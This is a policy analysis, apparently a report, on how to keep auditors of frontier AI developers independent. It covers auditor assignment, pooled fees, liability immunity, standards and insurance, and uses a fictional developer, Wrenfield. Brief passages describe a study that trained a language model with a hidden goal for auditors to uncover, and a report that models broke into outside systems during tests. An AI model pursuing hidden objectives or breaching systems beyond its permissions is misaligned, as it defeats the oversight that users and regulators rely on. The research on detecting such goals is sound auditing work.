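The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which may explain this pattern. In the year before the experiment, about 10 percent of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as punishment. Honest audits changed the plants' behavior because a regulator that could impose serious penalties would read them. An honest audit in Illinois would have less effect, since the state's maximum penalties are small for a large developer and its officials may see only a redacted report.

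The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence on the separate effect of accuracy pay. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. However, every auditor in the scheme started getting accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

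Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central pool pays auditors but the plant still chooses its own, the plant can pick a lenient one. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. A legislature that copied only one of these changes could not expect an 80 percent drop in false reports.

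Gujarat extended the reforms statewide in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and that plants pay a fixed fee. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

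The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in an important way. A second engineer can repeat a pollution measurement ten days later, but whether Wrenfield's safeguards are adequate is a judgment on which two honest auditors may disagree. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second opinion, they might write whatever they expected their colleagues to write. The method suits narrower questions better, such as whether Wrenfield's filters block 99 percent of a fixed set of attacks on a saved copy of the model.

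### Accountants, implants and aircraft

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. That left only four accounting firms large enough to audit the biggest companies.

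Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still paid their auditors, but the act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of each audit to step aside after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

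The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. In 46 percent of the audits it examined in 2023, two decades after the reforms, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but investors would not have known about these failures without the inspections. It is harder to say how much the act improved audits, because it covered every listed company and left no clean comparison group.

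The French company PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and secretly filled many of the implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. According to the EU's highest court in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010.

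PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, but it also deceived the inspectors, so the case is better evidence for surprise checks than against letting clients pay their auditors. The court held that EU law at the time did not generally require surprise visits. A 2017 regulation now requires at least one every five years. An AI developer could prepare for an announced audit even more easily than PIP did, for instance by tightening its filters for a week.

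The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized some Boeing engineers to approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continued to pay and manage them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software that most pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

A House committee reported in 2020 that some of these engineers knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the result catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each of these employees and has made it an offense for managers to interfere with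 their work.

The internal safety teams in the White House accord are more like Boeing's engineers than like outside auditors. They know the product well, but if an external auditor relies mainly on their reports, pressure on the internal team can distort both the reports and the audit.

### Hiring tools and online platforms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

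The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the employers that posted nothing may not have used a tool that the law covers. Outsiders cannot tell, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply.

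The city did little to check those decisions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the responsible agency in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

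Frontier laws are harder to evade in this way because revenue and computing power are easier to check than the role of a hiring tool. But the city's rules also leave the choice of method open, so an employer that can choose its auditor can also choose the method that makes its tool look best. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and they do not settle whether the auditor must test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) collected audits done under the law and found problems with its metrics and with the reliability of the data.

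The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor may not sell related services to the company in the 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

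The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Most had hired one of the four big accounting firms, which presumably also hope to sell other services to technology companies. The auditors still reported failures and gave several platforms a negative overall opinion. Auditors evidently will sometimes criticize the clients who pay them, especially where the duty is specific, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements.

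Vague duties were harder to audit. For these, some auditors measured a platform against its own interpretation of the law, and some gave no conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. Nobody has back-checked the platform audits as was done in Gujarat, so nobody knows how many failures the auditors missed. Frontier developers' duties are often just as vague, so their auditors will face the same temptation to accept the client's interpretation.

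### Which remedies suit a small industry

Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen leading developers and a few hundred people who specialize in evaluating their models, according to a January 2026 estimate by Brundage and colleagues. At that time, METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

**Assignment by government** would still work with so few auditors. Even if only two organizations are qualified to assess Wrenfield, choosing between them by coin toss stops the company from rewarding the more lenient one. The assignment should be random because an official who chose the auditor could send the harshest one to a company that had criticized the government. Wrenfield should be able to object on stated grounds, such as an auditor also advising its main competitor, but an official should decide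 whether the objection is valid.

Specialization complicates the draw, since an auditor good at finding deception may know little about microbes. The government could assign only the lead auditor and let it hire specialists. The FRONTIER Act would let its licensed assessors, the IVOs, do this. Because the industry is small, the same people will also keep meeting. An auditor who criticizes Wrenfield this year may be assigned to it again in three years, or want a job there.

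**Pooled fees** would complement assignment. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from government funding or a shared pool so that they do not depend on any one developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The cost would be small. If each very large developer paid $10 million a year into a pool, the smallest, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, would pay about 0.6 percent of its yearly revenue. The PCAOB already pays for its inspections with a levy on listed companies and brokers.

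Someone has to set the fee that a pool pays auditors. If it is too low, auditors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat, and developers would have reason to lobby for a low fee. Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Some insurers are also trying to exclude AI risks from their policies altogether.

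**Limits on dependence** are common in other industries, where an auditor may typically earn no more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client. Frontier AI has too few clients for this. An auditor paid equally by all six companies in the White House accord would still get about 17 percent of its income from each. To stay under 15 percent, it would need other work. This work might be auditing hospitals' AI systems, which would be harmless, or consulting for developers, which would create a new conflict of interest.

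**Rotation** looks weaker than its supporters hope. Gujarat's old rules already made plants change auditors after three years, and auditors still filed false reports in large numbers. A firm with a reputation for leniency could expect the next plant to hire it. Rotation also wastes knowledge, since an auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. It can also leave a developer with few choices. If four organizations are qualified and one of them helped design Wrenfield's monitoring last year, replacing the current auditor leaves only two candidates. Changing the lead auditor within the same firm every few years, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires, would bring in a fresh view and lose less knowledge.

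**Bans on financial ties** are the remedy lawmakers have used most. The U.S. House bill text bars a compliance auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and check their staff for conflicts, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on threats to IVOs' independence. None of these rules would stop Wrenfield from replacing a strict IVO with a lenient one.

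California's AB 1405 takes a similar approach to auditors. Its April 2026 draft, as summarized in *CA bills on AI auditing* (Cen, 2026), prohibited auditors from having any financial interest in a client except their fee. It also required auditors to wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited, or auditing a former employer.

Such gaps are a problem when experts are scarce. Many of the best-qualified people recently worked for a frontier developer and still own shares in it, which can be hard to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Recent employees who disclose their interests could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

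**Inspection of auditors** may be the most useful remedy for AI if developers keep choosing their own auditors. A second team could repeat a random share of each auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model, without telling the auditor in advance which tests it would repeat. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary use an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but the bill does not require regular or random checks, so an auditor might go years without one.

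Inspectors could also plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it, an idea from economic theory that Duflo and colleagues mention. This would be difficult in a chemical plant but is practical with software. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A regulator could use such exercises to test an auditor's skill, though an auditor that found a planted fault might still keep quiet about a real one to please a client.

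A shortage of auditors can both strengthen and weaken their independence. If the law requires an audit and only three organizations can do it, an auditor can afford to lose Wrenfield as a client, and Wrenfield may struggle to replace the auditor. But a regulator will hesitate to shut down one of the three. Accounting has raised the same worry since Andersen's collapse left four big firms.

### Whether victims should be able to sue the auditor

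Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even if its client would rather it weren't. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would remove most of that incentive for licensed IVOs, because its only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A city that suffered $2 billion in damage from a cyberattack but no injuries could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

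The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly and without justification, and despite an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations could not have committed willful misconduct.

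Victims would also have trouble getting evidence. The best proof that an auditor ignored a warning is usually in its own files, but the IVO could ask the court to dismiss the case before handing over any documents. Suppose Wrenfield's IVO never opened the raw results of the weapons trial, and its report gave no sign of this. The victims would need the IVO's files to learn what had happened, but they would have to state a convincing case before they could see them.

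The argument for immunity is that few organizations would accept the work without it. An IVO with thirty staff cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and it may be unable to insure against one. The organizations most willing to take the risk might be those with the least to lose. Others would fill their reports with disclaimers or refuse to give a clear opinion, making the reports less useful.

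Unlimited liability would also deter a small auditor less than it seems to. Suppose an IVO has $5 million in assets, and a careless assessment creates a 0.5 percent chance that a court will order it to pay $100 million. The expected award is $500,000, but the IVO can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is 0.5 percent of $5 million, or $25,000. Doing the work properly might cost far more than that. Shavell makes this point about companies that cannot pay for the full harm they cause, and it supports using inspections and licences as well as lawsuits.

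The argument against immunity is that the bill puts little in place of liability. It forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent facts, but the civil penalties in its section on IVOs apply only to developers. An IVO that lied to the government could be prosecuted under general federal law. A negligent one could lose its licence, but it might lose nothing and still be paid by its client if the regulator was slow, short of staff or afraid of losing one of its few assessors.

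In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wrote that auditors need oversight that makes them "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These groups may have been thinking mainly of auditors who leak secrets or criticize a client unfairly, but the same principle would protect the public from auditors who are too lenient. In France, women with PIP implants persuaded an appeal court in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would block such a claim against an IVO that made a comparable mistake.

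Congress could instead let victims sue for gross negligence, cap the damages, and require every IVO to carry insurance up to the cap. With a $100 million cap, the careless IVO in the example would cost its insurer about $500,000 in expected claims, and the insurer would have good reason to charge it more than a careful one. The IVO would then pay for its carelessness every year, before any disaster. If insurers were unwilling to cover AI auditors, the government could insure them and set the premiums according to what its inspectors found.

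## Who would set the standards and qualify the auditors?

No recognized body has written a standard for how much catastrophic risk from a frontier model is acceptable, and none accredits auditors to judge that risk. A company can already get a certificate for how it manages AI, but the certificate gives almost no information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

The six companies in the White House accord have nonetheless agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, so two developers could both keep the promise with audits that differ greatly in rigor. The criticism is accurate, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

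### From a standard to a certificate

A certificate depends on several organizations. One writes the standard, and an accreditor checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. A certifier then examines the company, and a customer or regulator relies on the result.

For AI management, this chain is complete. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and correct problems. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and covers the certifiers. It adds requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditors can use it as their criteria (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006*). BSI (2025), the British standards body, said the new standard would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

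Suppose Wrenfield, the fictional developer whose weapons trial was too small, hires BSI to certify it. BSI publishes the British edition of the standard and also sells certificates under it, so it matters that separate accreditors in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have approved BSI to certify companies against the standard. BSI's auditors would read Wrenfield's policies, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows them. The certificate would normally last three years, with a shorter check every year. Wrenfield could instead choose LRQA, which also has British accreditation. DIGIT reports that the big accounting firms were preparing AI audit programs too.

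Wrenfield would get a certificate for its management system. The auditors would confirm that the company has a process for assessing risk and uses it, but they would not repeat the weapons trial or attack the filters. A company also chooses which departments and products the certificate covers, so a buyer has to read the statement of scope.

Anthropic has held such a certificate, issued by Desai's firm, Schellman, since January 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. The certificate didn't predict how a model would behave in a badly configured exercise, so the break-ins don't show that Schellman did poor work.

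| Link in the chain | AI management systems | High-risk systems in the EU | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | One official standard in effect, on quality management | None agreed; each developer writes its own framework |
| Check on the examiner | National accreditors | National authorities designate notified bodies | California can designate assessors; federal licensing is only a bill |
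| Examiner | BSI, LRQA, Schellman and others | Usually the provider itself | METR, Apollo Research and others, by agreement with the developer |
| Who relies on the result | Mainly customers | Regulators and customers | The public, and Illinois officials from 2028 |

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as suitable accuracy and robustness. Two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards that spell out these requirements in detail. A company that follows an official standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

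The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith reports that the standards were due by August 2025 but slipped into 2026. In October 2025, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional step of letting a draft skip the final vote if national members approve it in the main consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the organizations then hold comments from the consultation for the next version. Companies may therefore have to build their procedures around standards with known faults.

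The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect on October 14, after the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

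The Commission reviews each standard before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*. If the remaining reviews also take about three months, CEN and CENELEC must adopt the other standards by about the end of August 2027 for them to be listed when the high-risk rules start on December 2. Companies would still need time to apply them. The delay also creates work for notified bodies, because a maker of biometric systems can assess itself only if it has fully applied the official standards.

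There is also a dispute over who writes the standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about the committee's transparency rules and its mix of experts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on November 27, 2026, to make the process more transparent. The dispute matters more than it would for an ordinary technical standard, because a committee that defines "suitable accuracy" for a hiring program is partly deciding how many people the program may wrongly reject.

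None of this work sets a limit for frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice covers those models, but it leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The American institute

CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2023, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how organizations can identify, measure and manage risks but does not set a limit on acceptable risk. NIST later circulated draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and, in January 2026, on running automated benchmark tests. Good guidance of this kind would help two auditors testing the same model get the same measurement, but they could still disagree about whether the model should be released.

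NIST accredits private laboratories that test encryption products, and a government program reviews the laboratories' reports before validating each product. A similar arrangement could work for narrow AI tests, such as measuring how often filters stop a fixed set of attacks. But manufacturers have at times waited more than a year for the government's review, and a frontier developer would have replaced its model by then.

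Several proposals would give CAISI a larger role. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three from spring 2026. CAISI would decide what counts as safe enough under the June draft of the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's framework, while under OpenAI's proposal it would set only the auditing method. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, prefers the first approach. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act by September.

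### The missing pass mark

Other dangerous industries have numerical safety targets. American guidance for large aircraft says that a failure likely to destroy the plane should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of parts, rather than flying a plane for the three billion hours that the rule of three would require to show it. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

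An auditor cannot do the same for Wrenfield's model. Its filter and monitoring system may each miss one attack in a thousand, but a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other. Multiplying the two rates could therefore make the safeguards look far more reliable than they are.

Auditors therefore rely on substitutes. They can check the model against thresholds the developer chose, compare it with an older model or a search engine, or judge whether the developer's argument is coherent. The laws and bills set standards in words rather than numbers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test would be whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. In the version of California's SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2026, the standard is a level of risk "appropriate in light of" a system's purpose, its likely misuses, the people it affects and the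 possible harm.

A regulator could set minimum requirements for evidence now, such as how many novices a trial must include, even though a full pass mark may be years away.

### Three ways to qualify an auditor

| Method | What the authority checks | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation under ISO rules | Competence, impartiality and consistent procedures | Accreditors already exist and work across borders | It needs an agreed standard to audit against |
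| Licence for each IVO's own method | The IVO's tests, staff, independence and plan for keeping up | New methods can start before anyone agrees on a standard | The regulator must be able to judge every plan |
| Public registry | Identity and basic conditions | Cheap and quick | A registered auditor may still be unskilled |

Accreditation suits work that many firms do in much the same way. It would be a good check on an auditor who examines Wrenfield's records, but a poor one on a team looking for hidden goals in a model, because the methods for that work change every few months. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program specific to frontier AI, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. Wrenfield would then need an auditor with a biosecurity endorsement, so a firm that had only reviewed management systems could not take the job. Brundage and colleagues also want a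 nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. It could revoke an accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

The FRONTIER Act would license each IVO based on a plan the IVO writes itself. The U.S. House text provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. These panels would help a regulator that has no microbiologists of its own, but they would probably draw on the same few specialists who want to work for IVOs.

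California combines AB 1405's registry with a higher grade, the IVO designation in SB 813. The July version of SB 813 created a seven-member commission, due by July 1, 2027, to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. Outside experts could propose advanced standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors over misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor records.

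The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It said established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. That is a strength of those bodies, but it is also why the European standards were late. The Assembly committee suggested working groups to partly address the Chamber's objection. TechNet, a trade association, worried more that several states would define best practice differently, and pointed to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

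### Should IVOs compete on method?

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants the government to set the outcomes and licensed organizations to compete over how to verify them. The attraction of competition is learning faster which methods work. Nobody knows the best way to find a dangerous capability, and a regulator that prescribed one test in 2026 might still be requiring it in 2029. If five IVOs use different methods, one may find a problem that the other four miss. The variety would also make it harder for developers to train a model to pass.

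Critics expect developers to hire whichever IVO is easiest to satisfy, and evidence from car inspections supports them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. IVOs would have much more freedom than those garages, which all had to apply the same legal limits, because a lenient IVO could defend an easy test as its approved method.

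The disagreement is over whether anyone can tell a better method from a more lenient one. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust again, but catastrophic risk has no clear pass mark, and an error in an assessment may become apparent only after people have died. If Wrenfield could pick an IVO whose method accepts small trials, that choice would largely determine the result.

Even Fathom, which supports a market for auditors, says a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification against ordinary harms "more naturally" than mandatory checks for catastrophic ones. It also notes that Anthropic's framework includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people, which is a reasonable worry about a bill that gives IVOs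 broad immunity.

An auditing system can keep a variety of methods without letting developers choose among them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits. The clearinghouse could go further and give more work to auditors who find more planted faults in blind exercises, so that IVOs would compete to find problems. For catastrophic risks this looks better than an open market, although an opt-in fee would let the least careful developers stay out.

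### How many auditors there are, and how many the laws need

Several accredited certifiers compete to certify AI management systems, but frontier models have only a few hundred specialist evaluators. When the Chamber and three technology associations opposed AB 1405, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", which is too harsh for management systems but closer to the truth for frontier models.

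By a rough calculation, the assessments and audits would require about 120 full-time workers. About seven companies would probably meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for very large developers. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six assigned to OpenAI, but each team covers only some of the risks. If a full assessment needed 15 people all year, seven companies would need 105. If ten developers also needed a yearly compliance audit by six people for three months, that would add the equivalent of 15 full-time workers.

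If the field has 300 specialists, that is 40 percent of them, and most already have jobs in research, government or the companies themselves. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, it suggests that mandatory audits of the largest developers are feasible if they start gradually, but that extending full assessments to fifty companies would require many more specialists. Accountants could do part of the work, such as checking records and internal controls. Desai argues that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

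Frontier audits have no standard price. At $500,000 per person, including overheads, the 15-person team would cost $7.5 million a year before computing costs. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for the added cost of complying with the EU's rules for certain high-risk systems. That estimate covers compliance as a whole, not an auditor's fee, but it shows that checking a hiring program is a much smaller business than checking a frontier developer.

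AI agents could read far more transcripts than people can, so an audit would need fewer staff. But the best agents come from the companies under audit. An auditor of Wrenfield should at least use a competitor's model and have people recheck a sample of the transcripts it read.

Europe's supply of notified bodies for AI is also uncertain, and its experience with medical devices is discouraging. Countries had designated only about 20 notified bodies under the stricter device rules when those rules took effect in May 2021. The EU later postponed deadlines for many older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because manufacturers could not get assessments in time. Demand under the AI Act should be smaller, since most providers will assess their own systems.

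### Should governments do the work themselves?

A government tester has no client to please, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons that private auditors may not see. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, enough for about 200 people at the same $500,000 each, compared with 120 in the estimate above. So cost is not a strong objection. Hiring is harder, because frontier developers can pay specialists far more than a civil service normally pays.

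Political independence is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the expertise and independence of federal agencies. It therefore wants the government to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing itself. An administration that wanted to help a favored company or punish a critic could influence one agency's test results more easily than those of five separate auditors. But private auditors who depend on a federal licence also face that pressure.

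Dividing the work between government and private auditors seems most sensible. Government would test for weapons capabilities, where secrecy matters most, set the minimum evidence required, and inspect the auditors. Private teams would examine the company's records, safeguards and research practices, which takes more people. Government needs enough experts of its own either way, because officials who cannot run a test will struggle to recognize a bad one.

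### What insurers could add

Insurers have helped create safety standards before. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers that covered fire losses. Desai describes a similar arrangement for AI agents, a joint offering from the American accountants' association and AIUC, which insures such agents. It combines a standard accountants' report on data controls with certification under AIUC's own standard, and testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

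This should work best for common, moderate losses, such as an agent that wrongly refunds thousands of customers. Insurers can count such losses and charge careless companies more. They have no record of past losses from catastrophes, so a premium would be based on guesswork and would give a developer little guidance about which safeguards to buy.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. They would also require frontier companies that sell to the government to have insurance that explicitly covers those risks. If every policy excludes AI, insurers have no reason to pay for an audit. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer and the company end up disputing what it covers after a disaster has happened.

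Nuclear power offers a model for insuring the largest losses. American operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. A similar pool for frontier AI would give Wrenfield's rivals a financial reason to object if it hired a lenient auditor, and those rivals would understand its technology better than any insurer.
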